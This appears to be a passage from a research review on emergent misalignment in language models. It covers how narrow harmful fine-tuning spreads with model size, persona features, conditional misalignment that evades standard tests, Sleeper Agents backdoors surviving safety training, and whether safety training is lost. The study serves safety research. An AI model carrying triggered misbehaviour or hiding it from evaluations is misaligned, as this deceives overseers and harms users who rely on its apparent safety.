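Models in the same family usually have similar designs and training data, so comparing them shows the effect of size more clearly. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) introduced datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, and reported emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It tested models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. That is twice GPT-4o's rate after training on insecure code, so misalignment can spread widely even in a model that is not very large.

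Several teams have tested Qwen3 at 8B and 32B, with conflicting results on the effect of size. Chua, Betley and colleagues used medical data in *Thought Crime* (2025). Schreiber and Goldstein report that the 32B model was misaligned about 42% of the time and the 8B model between 0% and 9%. Insecure code had no such effect on the 32B model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the 8B model had a slightly higher spread score than the 32B model. That score is an average over 13 datasets, so it could hide an effect of size that appears only with medical advice.

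The direction of the effect of model size can also differ between behaviours. In the same benchmark, Gemma 3 became more sycophantic at 12B than at 4B (0.116 compared with 0.005), but hallucination increased more at 4B than at 12B (0.271 compared with 0.200). These differences cancel out in the average, which was nearly identical for the two sizes.

Craig Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) tested open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and found low rates of misalignment at every size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite its correlation of −0.63 between model size and the outcome measure as a sign that larger models were less misaligned, but they also describe the measure as inverted, which seems to imply the opposite. The correlation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), so the study is weak evidence for either view.

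The most systematic comparison within a model family, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), used a different kind of training. Six sizes of Qwen3 were trained repeatedly on their own answers to harmful requests, written with a fixed cue, the word "Excellent". Compliance with harmful requests rose more at each larger size. In the 32B model it rose by 64 and 65 percentage points on two benchmarks, to near the maximum. The paper attributes the trend to the cue changing larger models' answers more, which gave those models more to learn from. The small models also started out more compliant, which left less room for an increase.

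| Models | Training | Smaller model | Larger model | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Insecure code | No significant loss | 1.5 points lost out of 10 | More spread |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | Bad medical advice | 0–9% misaligned | About 42% misaligned | More spread |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | Average of 13 datasets | Score of 0.24 | Score of 0.20 | Slightly less spread |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | Average of 13 datasets | Score of 0.22 | Score of 0.22 | None |
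| Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | Own answers written with a cue | Slight fall in compliance | Rise of about 64 points | More compliance at each size |

More of these comparisons favour the spread view than the separation view, but none isolates the effect of size. Models within a family can differ in pretraining text per parameter and in how they were trained to be assistants. None of the studies both tuned the learning rate for each model size and compared models that had learned the narrow behaviour equally well.

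Larger models may learn harmful behaviour faster. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found this on average when some of the fine-tuning data was harmful, although larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 seemed less susceptible. With reinforcement learning, the direction can depend on the task. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained 11 models in three simulated settings that rewarded harmful exploitation. Larger models learned less of it in a therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84), but more when advising users on what to do (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). Both studies are about how models learn a harmful behaviour rather than how far it spreads, but a model that learns more of the behaviour has more that could spread to other tasks.

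### How a small model can appear to keep a behaviour separate

A small model may show no spread because it hasn't learned the narrow behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment rises as the training loss falls, which makes this a serious concern and also affects how to interpret a result from Schreiber and Goldstein. They tested their models repeatedly during training on insecure code, and on average the models had learned 93% of the coding task at the last test before misalignment became detectable. This suggests that developers could prevent the spread by stopping training early.

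The models may have found a separate solution first and begun to generalize later, but misalignment can also seem to start late when it has been growing from the first step. Suppose the rate of bad answers follows the logistic formula from the previous section, starting at 1% on all prompts, and training pushes unrelated prompts 40% as far as coding prompts.

| Push on coding prompts | Insecure answers to coding prompts | Bad answers to unrelated prompts |
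|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 23% | 4% |
| 6.8 | 90% | 13% |
| 9.0 | 99% | 27% |

The coding score is almost at its limit by the second row, but the rate of bad answers outside coding doubles between the second row and the third. A test that could detect only rates above 20% would miss the spread until after the model had learned the task. If a small model ended training in the first row and a large one in the third, the small model would seem to confine the behaviour better, even though the push spread equally in both.

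Schreiber and Goldstein found that the timing of the spread varied. With medical advice, misalignment became detectable when the models had learned only 39% of the task on average. In one run of Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code, the model became less truthful before it had made any measurable progress in writing such code, and stopping training early can't prevent that kind of spread.

Incoherent answers can also hide spread, because studies usually leave them out of the misalignment rate. If a share *c* of a model's answers is coherent and a share *m* of those is misaligned, the true share of misaligned answers could lie between *cm* and *cm* + (1 − *c*). That range is about 40% to 41% for a model with 99% coherent answers and a misalignment rate of 40%, but 7% to 37% for one with 70% coherent answers and a rate of 10%. The second model's low rate is therefore poor evidence of separation.

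Leaving out incoherent answers can also make a small model look worse. Among the Qwen3 models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points at 8B and 12.9 at 32B. If nearly all their answers were coherent before fine-tuning, about 74% and 87% were coherent afterwards. Multiplying these shares by the spread scores gives about 0.17 for both models. This calculation is rough because the spread scores are not simple rates, but it suggests the small difference between these models may come from how the benchmark handles incoherent answers.

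Losing ability can also inflate the misalignment score, because a model that has forgotten a fact may give a wrong answer that a judge counts as a hallucination. The 4B Gemma model and the 14B Ministral model each lost more than 5 points of capability, so some of their measured misalignment may be ordinary forgetting.

### A shared feature behind the spread

In the earlier experiment on bad medical advice, training favoured a general solution over a narrow one. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that may be part of such a general solution.

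"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activations down into features. From 2.1 million features, the researchers selected the 1,000 whose activity increased most after training on bad advice or insecure code. They then strengthened or weakened each one while the model was answering. Ten features strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in web text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

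Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature became more active even though the model gave no misaligned answers in the test. Measuring the feature's activity could therefore reveal spread too weak to affect behaviour.

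In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned their rates almost to normal. They also traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers based on them did.

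Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also come to favour the same bad answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts on other subjects. It measured how much training raised the log-likelihood of a bad answer relative to a good one, using fixed pairs in which the medical model wrote the bad answer. On the main set of 50 pairs, the average increase was 0.45 for the medical model, 0.47 for the financial model and 0.41 for the sports model.

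The shared feature may not extend to all harmful data. Li and colleagues calculated the direction in which misalignment shifted the activations of Olmo, a 32-billion-parameter model. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Misalignment fell by about half on average when the team rewrote the same content as code instead of advice.

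Behaviour learned from advice may therefore spread further than behaviour learned from code partly because the test questions also ask for advice. This complicates comparisons between model sizes, because a larger model might separate code from conversation more clearly while still treating all advice alike. Wang and colleagues' main experiments used only GPT-4o, so they don't show whether the toxic persona feature becomes more influential as models grow.

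### How later training removes the spread

To study persistence, we can treat the narrow behaviour as the old task and later safety training as the new one. Forgetting is then desirable, and a larger model that forgets less could be harder to correct.

Wang and colleagues found that misalignment in GPT-4o was easy to remove. They took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code in batches of four examples. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on good health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. The paper gives the number of good examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but both are far fewer than the 6,000 examples that caused the misalignment.

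The narrow behaviour lasted longer than the broader misbehaviour. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, although both behaved almost normally in conversation. Training on an unrelated subject had mostly suppressed the general trait, so the remaining behaviour was closer to the separate solution that the original training had not reached. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still more common than normal after 180 steps.

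*Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that such a recovery may be incomplete. It tested later fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, mixing good data into the original training, and adding prompts containing explicit requests for the bad behaviour to that training. All three could make a model look aligned in standard tests, but when a prompt contained certain cues, the model could still be as broadly misaligned as an untreated one.

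The logistic formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance of a bad answer, and harmful training adds 2 to the log-odds of a bad answer on all prompts and another 5 on prompts with a particular cue. The chance rises to 7% without the cue and 92% with it. If later training on ordinary prompts removes only the general increase of 2, the chance falls back to 1% without the cue but only to 60% with it, and a test that never includes the cue would show a full recovery.

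### Hidden behaviours in larger models

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues had found this kind of persistence earlier, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. The behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the last method sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more accurately, which hid the behaviour better.

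The hidden behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. This fits the idea that larger models keep different behaviours more separate, because safety training on ordinary prompts would then interfere less with a response that depends on a trigger. Such separation would limit the spread of a harmful behaviour but also make it harder to correct. However, the larger models may have learned the trigger more thoroughly, and the models tested are too old for the result to settle what happens in current ones.

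*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that deception which arises unintentionally should be even harder to remove than the deception in this experiment, because researchers wouldn't know what to look for. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't always true. Their model's misalignment was unintended, but a small amount of good data removed most of it without targeting any particular misbehaviour. How hard a behaviour is to remove may depend more on whether it has a trigger than on whether it was trained deliberately.

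More recent work has not established how persistence changes with model size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a planted behaviour appeared more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but called the effect of size on persistence an open question.

### Whether larger models lose safety training faster

Safety training is itself a late and relatively small addition to a model, so later training might undo it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. In their theory, the model behaves like two connected springs, with the larger dataset as the stiffer one. If *D* is the amount of data and Δ*K* is the change in the KL divergence between the model and that data, then a given disturbance produces roughly

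*D*_pretraining × Δ*K*_pretraining = *D*_safety × Δ*K*_safety

If a model is pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and safety-trained on 3 million, the disturbance would shift it a million times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining data. The theory treats all the data as if the model had learned it together, so it leaves out the order of training, which is central to catastrophic forgetting. It also implies that a narrow harmful behaviour learned from a few thousand examples should disappear quickly. This is consistent with how easily GPT-4o recovered, but not with the persistence of triggered behaviours.

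Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They repeated the experiment with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive data deteriorated faster at first, and then the decline slowed. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones also deteriorated faster at the start and more slowly afterwards.

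This may mean that larger models return to their pretraining behaviour more readily, but they could also just learn the unsafe answers faster. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because the new data directly taught the behaviour being measured. The amount of pretraining may also contribute. When Ji and colleagues compared copies of TinyLlama pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, the copies with more pretraining also deteriorated faster at first. Springer and colleagues similarly found that long pretraining makes models more fragile.

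Another of their experiments shows no consistent effect of model size. The team saved each model at three points during ordinary fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones and vice versa. Moving a model back towards its earlier behaviour always gave a lower training loss than moving it forward, as the theory predicts. But the difference between the two directions was larger for Llama 2 13B in four of nine comparisons and larger for the 7B model in the other five.

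Later training doesn't always undo safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models to be safe and then to be helpful, and measured how much of the safety improvement remained:

persistence = (*S*_both − *S*_helpful) / (*S*_safe − *S*_helpful)

Here *S* is the safety score after both stages of training, after helpfulness training alone, or after safety training alone. If these scores were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, persistence would be 0.75. A value of 0 means the second stage erased the safety benefit, and a value of 1 means it had no effect on safety. Most of the improvement persisted in every model the paper tested. Helpfulness training doesn't directly teach unsafe answers, which may explain why it did less damage than Ji and colleagues' data. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen sizes using only data that directly opposed the earlier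 training, so their results don't show that larger models would lose more of their safety training during ordinary fine-tuning.
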